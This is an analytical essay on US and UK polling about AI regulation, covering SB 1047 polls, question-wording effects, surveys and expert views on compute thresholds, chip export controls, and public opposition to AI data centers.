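Many respondents have no opinion on a technical bill until a pollster asks for one. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions, so many people changed sides between interviews, in no clear direction, that he concluded they had no real view. Researchers later called such answers non-attitudes. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third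 gave an opinion, though far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

Future of Life Institute data suggest that SB 1047 drew many answers of this kind. In July, 38% of voters were unsure whether their representatives should vote for the bill. When the same people had to call it too aggressive, "just right" or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option, nearly all of them chose an answer, and 60% chose "just right". More than a third of the sample therefore rated the bill's strictness while unsure whether it should pass.

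Leaving out a "not sure" option can also make support look much larger. In the July poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill if it passed, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. In September, YouGov gave respondents only two choices, and 80% said he should sign. If we exclude the unsure voters, support in July was 79% (52/66), almost the same as in September.

Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) takes its headline figure from a question that did not allow "not sure" as an answer. The question just before it did allow "not sure", and 78% supported the bill while 12% opposed it. Without that option, support rose by 2 points and opposition by 8, so the lead narrowed from 66 points to 60.

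People also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an experiment in which most people agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, but most people in a separate group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Pollsters can reduce this bias by asking people to choose between two positions. AIPI offered no such choice in its June 2026 question about AI smarter than humans, so acquiescence may have inflated the 82% agreement.

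Polls that list a bill's provisions have a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 AIPI described eight parts of SB 1047 in one line each and asked whether voters supported or opposed them. Opposition never exceeded 13%. One of the eight was a compute-based rule that would make cloud companies track who builds AI models and assess the risks. It had 59% support, with 11% opposed and 31% unsure. The description mentioned no drawback, so these figures are weak evidence of how the rule would fare in a campaign against it.

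One-sided arguments have a larger effect, partly because most people have few thoughts to counter them with. John Zaller argues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people usually answer a survey from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, such as lost jobs if the pollster has just mentioned them. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that hearing strong arguments from both sides tends to cancel much of this effect. The SB 1047 polls are consistent with this finding, since the results with arguments from both sides fall between the results with arguments from only one side.

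Endorsements let people form a view without studying the policy. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students judged a welfare proposal largely by which party they believed had backed it, even when its content clashed with their usual views. Most voters can't assess rules for training an AI model, so they may rely heavily on endorsements.

Sponsors influence results through all of these choices and through what they decide to publish. A sponsor's interest is a reason to check a poll's wording, but it isn't enough to reject the results. AIPI wanted the bill to pass, but a question worded by a critic largely confirmed its main result. The Chamber of Commerce poll had an ordinary sample, but its wording was flawed.

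### Surveys that brief people first

One way to deal with non-attitudes is to inform people before asking for their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents a briefing and has them rate arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from both sides review the material. The results give some idea of what the public might think after hearing a fair debate, rather than what it currently thinks.

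In February 2024 the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters from an online panel. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 77% favoured an international agency to regulate large-scale AI, including 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans. The agency would inspect large projects for compliance with international rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear programmes.

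The final question in the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was whether the United States should work with other countries on a treaty "to regulate large-scale AI programs". It did not mention the agency or its inspections, which voters had read about in the briefing.

The explanation of "large-scale" matters more for compute-based rules. Voters read about programs that might be highly intelligent and autonomous, with advanced capabilities. They also read that some experts feared humans could lose control of such programs, while others considered this unrealistic. The section on the treaty did not mention computing power, training cost or the number of parameters. Respondents would have understood "large-scale" to mean powerful and possibly dangerous, so the 77% is evidence of support for regulating such systems, whatever method a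 regulator uses to identify them.

Before answering, voters considered one argument for the treaty and one against. The argument for it was that AI problems cross borders, and 85% found this convincing. The argument against it was that a global agency would gain sweeping power over private businesses and violate national sovereignty, and 58% found this convincing. At least 43% therefore found both convincing. More than twice as many voters found the argument for the treaty very convincing (48%) as found the argument against it very convincing (22%).

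Some of the support was lukewarm. Just before the final question, voters rated the treaty from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Only 67% gave it more than 5. So at least 10 percentage points of the 77% came from people who found the treaty tolerable at best.

The program ran another survey in the summer of 2025, with 1,202 adults from several online panels. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares its results with those of 2024:

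| Proposal | All, 2024 | All, 2025 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% | 79% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Disclosure of how developers trained it | 72% | 74% | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |
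| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 83% | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 83% | 83% | 86% | 78% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without human control | 81% | 74% | 77% | 75% | 85% | 77% |

Overall support for the three kinds of oversight barely changed, but Republican support rose and Democratic support fell, reversing the gap between the parties. This may be because a Republican administration would now be in charge of the testing. The switch to surveying all adults and using different panels may also have contributed.

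The 77% has no such comparison because a treaty on large-scale AI is not among the second survey's proposals, as listed in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Support for the closest substitute, the weapons treaty, fell by 7 points. Opinion may therefore be less stable on international rules than on domestic ones.

People can evidently find an objection convincing and still want the rule. Between the two surveys, more people found opposing arguments convincing, even where support did not fall. In 2024, 51% found it convincing that government should wait for clear evidence of harm because too much caution would hurt innovation, compared with 60% in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All five arguments against government testing became more convincing, by about 6 points on average,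 but support for testing fell by only 2 points.

The briefings are not perfectly neutral. Before seeing any arguments, respondents read that AI testing would resemble new drug testing, and that the treaty on large-scale AI would be modeled on nuclear and biochemical weapons treaties. Both comparisons make regulation seem normal. The surveys also give each side equal space, which lobbyists and advertisers will not do.

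### What survives a change of wording

Counting only the people who took a side makes the polls easier to compare. On that basis, support for SB 1047 was 75% in AIPI's July poll, 72% in early August and 71% in the joint poll. Support for the University of Maryland's treaty, a very different proposal, was 77%. With one-sided questions, support was 87% in YouGov's national survey and 38% in Bold Decision's. So a majority still supports regulating powerful AI when the objections are stated fairly, but not when the description leaves out what the regulation is for.

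The exact level of support is much less reliable. Even within AIPI's June 2026 survey, it ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question. A 10-point difference between two polls with different wording is almost no evidence that opinion has changed or that one proposal is more popular than the other.

Opinions on who should regulate depend even more on the question. Bold Decision asked whether AI policy was best made at the federal or state level, and California voters chose the federal level by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act. The results are compatible, because someone can prefer a national law and accept a state law until there is one.

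Support is also likely to fall in a real dispute, when voters hear which politicians and companies are on each side. The joint poll's question with named backers is the closest to this situation. Its 15-point lead, with 19% unsure, probably predicts support for a contested bill better than the 37-point lead on the first question.

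## Has the public been asked about computing power itself?

Pollsters have occasionally asked about computing power, but mostly in questions about overseeing large facilities or keeping chips from China. No published poll of the general public appears to include a figure in FLOP, a training threshold or a proposed cap on training compute, although a single question in a long survey would be easy to miss.

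The polls on SB 1047 could have filled this gap, because the bill had a compute threshold. But in its main question in July 2024, which the Future of Life Institute published, AIPI described the companies covered only as "companies that develop advanced AI". It gave supporters' and opponents' arguments without mentioning how officials would identify those companies.

### Overseeing large facilities

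A British question about large clusters of chips is the closest a poll has come to asking about a compute-based rule for AI safety. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict controls on the most advanced AI, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults on January 16–17, 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 76% supported monitoring large compute clusters and 71% supported a licensing regime.

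ControlAI's summary doesn't give the exact wording of the question or the share opposed. Both matter because few people know what a compute cluster is. One respondent may have imagined inspectors looking for dangerous experiments, and another a register of buildings that use a lot of electricity. ControlAI reports majority support for all its proposals, from 60% for prohibiting AI smarter than humans to 87% for a safety regime. The 76% may therefore reflect a general wish for safer AI more than an opinion about hardware.

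The closest American poll question comes from AIPI's July 2024 poll on SB 1047, in which most voters supported requiring cloud companies to track who builds AI models.

Of the questions that mention computing power, these two are the most relevant to thresholds. A regulator that wants to check a developer's training figures needs information from the owners of the chips, and most respondents seem willing to let the government collect it. But the questions don't show whether people want a certain amount of computation to trigger legal duties.

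### Denying computing power to rivals

In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute. The institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to cloud computing from US companies, while 9% wanted to let them keep that access.

That announcement only summarises the question, but the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* contains the full text of what looks like the same one. AIPI put it to 1,053 people on May 3, probably in 2023 or 2024. Respondents read that Chinese companies could get around export controls on chips by renting computing power from Google or Amazon. They also read that a restriction could speed up China's own chip industry and damage business relationships. AIPI then asked, "Should we restrict Chinese companies' access to cloud compute?"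 61% said yes, 10% said no and 30% didn't know.

More recently, AIPI asked 1,023 likely voters about three bills in Congress on June 18, 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) gives these results:

| Bill | What it would do | Support | Oppose | Republicans in support | Democrats in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthen congressional oversight of exports of advanced AI chips to countries of concern | 66% | 13% | 72% | 63% |
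| MATCH Act | Require allies to match US controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China | 63% | 14% | 77% | 59% |
| Chip Security Act | Require exporters to add security checks to advanced chips and report signs of diversion to banned buyers | 60% | 15% | 68% | 57% |

In the same poll, 64% said the United States should restrict sales of advanced chips "when national security requires it", and 25% preferred to maximise exports. That wording makes restriction hard to reject, because respondents who choose exports must put them ahead of a stated national security need.

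The party differences suggest that people answer such questions with China in mind. Republicans supported each of the three bills more than Democrats did, by 9 to 18 points, whereas Democrats are usually more supportive of safety rules for American developers. If voters thought of chip controls as another kind of AI safety rule, Democrats would probably have supported the bills more. AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, also thinks the results show that voters see advanced chips mainly as a national security matter.

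So these polls are weak evidence of public support for thresholds, because someone can want to keep chips from Chinese companies so that American companies can train the largest models without restriction.

A poll question that mentions computing power can measure support for making it easier to obtain. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *AI Polling Report* (2023) describes a September 2023 survey of 1,006 American adults, who read that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had "captured the market for processing power". They were then asked whether to regulate these companies as public utilities, which would have to offer small businesses equal access at uniform prices. Of the respondents, 76% agreed and 24% disagreed, but the question included no "not sure" option and no opposing argument. The policy addresses large companies' power over their customers, and it might let more developers afford a large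 training run.

### Limiting training at home

None of these questions were about limiting how much computation an American or British company may use to train a model. Evidence on similar restrictions is indirect and inconsistent.

In AIPI's September 2023 poll, 67% thought the power of AI models should be restricted. "Power" could mean a model's abilities, its influence on society or the computation behind it. AIPI's 2026 question about a temporary ban on more powerful systems was clearer, but only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory safety standards.

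*Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025) reports a much smaller survey, which asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals. Majorities supported 17 of them, including 91% for measures to label AI content. Only 38% supported the other, slowing the overall pace of AI development. The sample is too small and narrow to predict how the country would vote on a cap, but it shows that people can support almost every safeguard on a list without supporting a limit on development itself.

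### A popular goal can have an unpopular instrument

A poll about a law's goal, such as preventing disasters, doesn't show that people support its method, such as a compute threshold. People can agree that powerful AI needs oversight but disagree about which models to oversee and how.

Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup notes that the survey did not explore specifics. The 80% could include people who want a compute threshold, people who want to regulate only AI used in hospitals and banks, and people who mainly want their personal data protected.

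Some of the best evidence on specific policies concerns an alternative to compute thresholds. In the 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, most people supported government testing of AI programs selected by their use, for example in decisions on loans, medical coverage or hiring. A small program that screens job applicants would need testing, while a model trained with 10^26 FLOP might not if nobody planned to use it for such decisions. Supporters of this proposal may well accept a compute threshold too, but their answers don't show whether they would.

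Combining results from separate questions can also make agreement look broader than it is. In the ControlAI poll, 76% backed cluster monitoring and 71% backed licensing, but the share who support both could be anywhere from 47% to 71%.

- The share backing both can't be higher than the smaller figure, so it is at most 71%.
- 24% did not back monitoring and 29% did not back licensing. If these were entirely different people, 53% of the public would have rejected at least one proposal, which leaves 47% who backed both.

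The share supporting both is therefore somewhere between 47% and 71%. If the answers were unrelated, it would be 0.76 × 0.71, or about 54%. It is probably higher, since people who like one kind of oversight tend to like others. But a law containing both could, in principle, lack majority support even though a large majority supports each part. Each added provision widens the range. If the law also prohibited AI smarter than humans, which 60% support, the share supporting all three policies could be anywhere from 7% to 60%. YouGov could find the real number by counting the respondents who gave each combination of answers.

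For compute thresholds, we have only one of the two figures needed for this calculation. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. The share who want both such standards and a compute threshold to determine who must follow them could be anywhere from 0% to 78%.

### What experts think of compute thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative put the question directly to experts. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Those invited were 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts, drawn from government, business, universities and civil society, and 111 AI researchers from outside it.

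The experts rated 98 statements about different kinds of threshold on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for nine statements about training compute:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |
| A company that exceeds a compute threshold should assess the risks further | 0.97 |
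| It should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| A company that exceeds a compute threshold should notify the government | 0.65 |
| Scaling laws, which relate compute and data to performance, should inform compute thresholds | 0.31 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds | 0.24 |
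| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The strongest agreement was that regulators should not judge a system unacceptable based on compute alone. This view is compatible with the EU's rule but counts against a cap on compute.

Experts were much less sure that compute thresholds should exist. Their average rating was 0.28, close to neutral, compared with 1.13 for thresholds based on a model's capabilities and the safeguards around it, and 1.07 for thresholds based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The statement about defining some thresholds by training compute also divided the experts more than any of the other 97 statements.

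Experts gave higher scores to the duties that would apply above a threshold, but this doesn't show that they wanted a threshold. Someone who opposes compute thresholds can still agree that a company should do more testing if it exceeds one set by law. Also, about 150 people answered the early question about defining thresholds, but only about 115 answered the later one about duties. If sceptics were more likely to quit partway through, the later averages are too high.

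Some of the division was between private-sector experts and the rest. On using compute thresholds to identify systems for further scrutiny, private-sector experts averaged −0.17 and the others averaged 0.79. The size of this gap is uncertain because only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector. The published confidence interval appears to contain a misprint, but a range from 0.43 to 1.48 points fits the other figures, and even the low end would be a noticeable difference. The gap suggests that companies might resist thresholds even when the only consequence is more testing.

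Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their survey never asked whether thresholds were appropriate at all, an omission that may have implied they were. The participants were also self-selected from an invited group, and some already had a professional interest in the subject, including Lennart Heim, who co-wrote a leading defence of compute thresholds.

Alongside the survey, the OECD held what it called a public consultation. Visitors to its AI website could answer six open-ended questions, including one on how far thresholds based on "compute power" were appropriate for reducing the risks of advanced AI. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to asking the public about compute thresholds. But only 45 people took part, having heard about it through a blog post, email or LinkedIn. They included Heim again, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of compute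 thresholds.

Twenty-six participants said compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold, three considered them sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed them. These results are some evidence about the debate among specialists, but not about public opinion, because the participants were not a representative sample of the general population.

### Delegation or no opinion?

There are two plausible explanations for why the public might strongly support regulating powerful AI but have expressed no view on compute thresholds. People may be content to let experts choose the method, as they do with safety limits for medicines. Or they may have no opinion that a legislator could rely on if the method became controversial.

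Some evidence is consistent with people delegating the technical details. In the University of Maryland survey, respondents learned that the government or an approved independent body would test AI programs, partly against "best practices established by professionals". Most favoured the proposal without seeing the tests or the pass marks. Americans also seem to care who oversees AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, researchers at RAND, asked 2,000 American adults what kinds of organisation they would trust to manage increasingly powerful AI, and found very strong support for monitoring.

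But people are less willing to delegate to those they don't trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans that covered both mild measures, such as slowing AI development, and bans on advanced systems. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions.

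Public distrust of officials is a weak point for any testing rule. When the Program for Public Consultation presented arguments against government testing, the most persuasive, which 69% found convincing, was that federal bureaucrats would gain excessive power over AI and could build their own biases into the tests. An opponent of compute thresholds could easily adapt this argument by saying that bureaucrats had picked an arbitrary number.

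The evidence that many people have no opinion is more direct. In the AIPI poll on chip bills, 21% to 25% neither supported nor opposed each bill, compared with 15% to 18% on AIPI's three support-or-oppose questions about safety testing that month. In both of AIPI's questions with full wording on cloud computing, about three in ten were unsure. Question wording may explain part of the difference, but these results are what we would expect if people found computing power harder to judge than testing.

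Many people also lack the background to form a view. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 31% said they had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Even some specialists were unsure about the details of compute thresholds. In the expert survey, the two statements with the most "I don't know" answers, at 14% and 12%, were about how many tiers of thresholds there should be.

Both explanations can be true of the same voter, who may know nothing about training compute but firmly believe that an independent agency should choose the method. When opponents attack a bill, criticism of the threshold will have little effect on voters who have deliberately left the method to experts, unless it also damages their trust in those experts. But many voters who have never thought about the method may be persuaded that the threshold is arbitrary, especially if they hear that argument before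 they hear a defence.

### A question that would tell them apart

A pollster could test these explanations by offering delegation and having no opinion as separate answers. For example:

> Suppose the government required safety tests for the most powerful AI models before their release. How should it decide which models to test?
>
> - By the amount of computing power the developer used to train the model
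> - By the model's results on a short test of dangerous abilities
> - By the number of people expected to use the model
> - Independent technical experts should choose the method
> - I don't have an opinion on this

The pollster should vary the order of the first four answers and briefly explain each method. Asking the question once would not be enough, since some people would choose "independent technical experts" just because it sounds sensible.

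Interviewing the same people again a month later would help identify these answers. If most of those who chose experts did so again, they probably meant it. If many switched between methods with no clear pattern, their answers would look more like the non-attitudes Converse found.

The pollster should also test how support for a whole rule changes with the way it selects models. Before the question above, respondents could be randomly assigned to rate one of four versions of a testing law. One version would not mention how models are selected, while the others would select them by training compute, a test of abilities or a method chosen by experts. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment took a similar approach but did not vary how models were selected.

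To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two versions, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected level of support. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,300 people per group, so the four groups would need about 5,300 in total. Weighting would raise this number. A normal poll of 1,000 people, with 250 in each group, could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

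Equal support for all four versions would not prove delegation, because people who skipped over the method would produce the same result. So after the first rating, respondents should read a strong criticism of their version and rate it again. The criticism of the compute version could be that a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Respondents should also see a reply from the rule's defenders, with the order of the criticism and reply randomized, since voters in a real campaign might hear either side first.

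If support for a rule based on computing power held up under criticism, and most people consistently wanted experts to choose the method, legislators could adopt a computing-power threshold without first persuading voters that it was the best method. If support depended on which argument people heard first, legislators would have to make the case for the threshold before opponents criticized it.

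## Is opposition to data centers support for limits on computing power?

Data centers are buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models and to run much of the rest of the internet. They are the only form of computing power many voters ever encounter, and most Americans do not want one nearby. Opponents object mainly to the effects on water, electricity and the local area. Perhaps a quarter to a third of the opposition depends on concern about AI itself, and a smaller share depends on concern about the dangers that compute thresholds address.

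### How many people object

In the October survey for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 66% of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community, according to The Pulse of NH. The national figure would be much lower if people objected only to having a data center near them.

The level of opposition depends partly on which answers pollsters offer. In March, Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,000 adults and found that 71% opposed a local data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." At almost the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area and 30% were neutral. Among people who took a side, the share opposed was nearly identical in the two polls.

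Opposition to data centers then grew. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center) reports that 61% were opposed in the summer. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) cites an Economist/YouGov poll that found 60% opposed in June. *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (YouGov) reports that opposition had reached nearly two-thirds by the end of August, and that 51% called new data centers bad for the country.

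Two polls in May found more support than opposition. The question in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) described data centers as powering the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth and streaming, and did not mention AI. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI developers, conducted the other poll. It surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

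The table also includes an August poll by the firm Public First, which ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes. ITIF is a think tank that wants the United States to build more data centers.

| Poll on a local data center | Dates (2026) | Oppose | Support | Opposition among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
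| Gallup | March 2–18 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Napolitan News Service | May 5–6 | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Milltown Partners, reported by Axios | May 10–20 | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| YouGov, reported by Draeger | June | 60% | 24% | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First, for ITIF | August 8–12 | 46% | 26% | 64% |

The flattering description probably explains much of the Napolitan result. The Milltown result is harder to explain, and it deserves less weight than the Gallup and Annenberg results, which come from random samples.

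Public First also asked people in 15 large countries about building more AI data centers. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests* reports that support was lowest in the United States, at 26%. Support was about 30% in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. Public First's slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), call the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon", but the gap of about 4 points between the United States and western Europe is too small to justify that.

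### Why people object

When pollsters list possible problems with data centers, most people say they are concerned about each one. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,202 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Between 73% and 77% were concerned about each of higher electricity bills, water use, noise, and agreements negotiated without public input.

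Open-ended questions make opponents' reasons easier to tell apart. Gallup asked one in an April web survey. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that half of opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as utility bills. Pollution, including noise, came up in 16% of answers.

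Fewer opponents mentioned AI. The news site Zeale reports that 14% expressed negative views of AI in general, 13% had a specific concern such as misuse, privacy or overreliance, and 12% worried about jobs or AI replacing workers. Opponents could give more than one reason, so the share who gave at least one of these three is between 14% and 39%, depending on how much the three groups overlap.

Public First's August poll provides a second estimate, because it asked whether America should build more data centers for different purposes. It found that 24% opposed building them for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, while 33% opposed building them for training AI models. If everyone in the first group is also in the second, the AI purpose accounts for 9 of the 33 points, or 27% of the opposition. This question is also the closest any of these polls comes to asking about training,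 and the public was split, with 31% in favour and more than a third taking no side.

Both estimates could be too low, since people who dislike the AI industry may still give a concrete reason such as water. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills in an experiment. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three facilities on their merits, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. In the Public First poll, twice as many people opposed a local data center (46%) as a local warehouse (23%), although a warehouse also needs far less water and electricity.

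However, people can dislike the industry because they worry about jobs, privacy or the wealth of technology companies, without fearing dangerous models. In the ABC poll, 72% opposed a local data center and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, so fewer than half of the opponents could have seen a high risk.

Annenberg's results also suggest that the opposition is not mainly concern about AI. Opposition rose by 12 points, while the shares of people who expected AI to harm the country and who wanted more regulation barely changed. Heavy users of AI were also almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60%) as people who had not used AI in the past month (64%), although far fewer of them expected AI to have a negative effect on the country (29%, compared with 54%). This makes it less likely that opposition rose because more people learned what data centers are for and an existing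 dislike of AI began to affect their answers, since heavy users should then be noticeably less opposed.

### One ban, two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports on a June survey that tested whether AI rules would change voters' views on local data centers. Voters first chose between banning a data center from their community and allowing one with no AI-specific rules; 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data center. When the second option was changed to a data center with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data center.

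The 19-point drop is too large to be due to chance. Even if AIPI had asked only half of its sample each version, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points. The guardrails reduced support for the ban by a third (19/57), which is close to the estimates from the other polls.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) draws a stronger conclusion, that "what voters oppose is data centers without rules," but 38% of voters still chose a ban when the alternative was a data center with rules. AIPI also claims that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the question that offered a ban, because only 47% of all voters accepted a data center with guardrails there. They appear to come from a separate question in which the only alternative was a data center without rules.

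The guardrails were also a package covering safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protections for workers. Someone who cared only about jobs could have switched sides because of the worker protections.

Conditions unrelated to AI can be just as effective. When ARI asked voters about a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for the electrical infrastructure it needed and went through a public review, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. *POLLING MEMO*, from the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, reports that support exceeded opposition by 25 percentage points for data centers that run on clean energy. AIPI's guardrails may therefore have worked partly by making the project sound responsible.

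A pollster could isolate the effect of AI safety rules on support for data centers by randomly assigning people to be asked about one of four projects: one with AI safety rules, one with rules on water and bills, one with both, or one with neither. AIPI's survey can't replace that experiment. It also can't show that a random sample would give the same answers, or that residents in a real dispute would believe a developer's promises.

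Support for a temporary ban falls in a similar way when people have an alternative. In Milltown's poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed it. *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Oregon voters would temporarily block data centers that serve AI. But when ARI offered a choice between a moratorium and clear rules on transparency, community input and electricity bills, 23% chose the moratorium and 57% chose the rules. Some people may not have thought through what a ban would do. Caltech researchers found that some respondents did not realise that a state or national ban would also stop a data center in their own county.

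### Pauses, ballots and a bill in Congress

Opponents have won many local fights. New Orleans passed a one-year ban early in 2026 after a company considered building a data center there. Axios quotes the council president saying the city first had to "figure out what the hell a data center is in the law". Defining data centers for zoning would not make any AI model safer. Seattle had also passed a temporary ban by July, according to Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026).

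In New Jersey, Pemberton Township banned data centers in February, and several other towns have since restricted them. Stockton University's *Stockton Poll* found that 56% of the state's voters would support a ban in their own town. Monterey Park, California, held a public vote on a permanent ban in June. New York and Texas had both stopped issuing permits for large data centers by the time Annenberg published its summer survey. Texas did so even though its leaders had courted the industry.

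Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill that would temporarily stop companies from building or enlarging AI data centers. Draeger judged in June that it was very unlikely to become law soon. President Trump would almost certainly veto it, since he has said that towns that refuse data centers will be "backwards and poor". If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

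The effect on construction is already large. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites an estimate by the climate news outlet Heatmap that companies have cancelled projects worth more than $260 billion this year. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest American technology companies planned $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centers. The figures are not directly comparable, because a project's value may cover several years of spending and a cancelled project can reappear elsewhere.

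### Buildings and training runs

Restrictions on data center sites limit where companies can put computing power, whereas a training threshold depends on how much they use to train one model. A developer that can't build in New Orleans can try another state, or a country where data centers are popular. Moving wouldn't exempt it from the EU's threshold, which covers any model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it.

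Siting limits also don't affect existing chips, and a developer with half as many chips can still train a model with the same total compute by running them for about twice as long. The delay might matter to a company racing its competitors.

A general ban on data centers restricts computing for banks, hospitals and universities too. If it made computing scarce and expensive, the largest AI developers would be best able to pay. Compute thresholds, by contrast, are meant to place duties on those developers and spare everyone else. A company that still finds a site also has no new obligation under a ban to test its models, protect them against theft or report incidents.

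People who want to limit AI can still see value in local fights against data centers. If enough places refuse to host them, the supply of computing power will grow more slowly, which could delay the largest training runs because they need the most chips. Local campaigns also bring together people who rarely cooperate. According to Mother Jones, a website that tracks the movement counts 268 groups in 37 states. Critics of AI range from Sanders on the left to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the right. A movement of that size could become a constituency for federal rules on AI models.

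The coalition against data centers might not stay united behind limits on computing power, because companies can meet many of its demands without changing how they train AI. Technology companies could sign a pledge on electricity costs, as several did at the White House in March, and still build the same models. ARI found 73% support for a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that covers public input, transparency and electricity, but not AI safety.

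The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center how large a tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% said it would take more than $1 million. Answers about hypothetical payments are unreliable, but a rebate doesn't make AI safer, so people who would accept one probably don't oppose the data center mainly because of AI risk.

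Data centers also divide the parties more than safety standards do. In the ABC poll, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a local data center, a gap of 23 points. AIPI found a gap of 5 points on mandatory safety standards. In the Public First poll, Republican voters favoured more data centers for training AI by 46% to 24%, while Democratic voters opposed them by 41% to 29%. Campaigners who tie compute rules to opposition to data centers could therefore lose some of the Republican support those rules might otherwise have.

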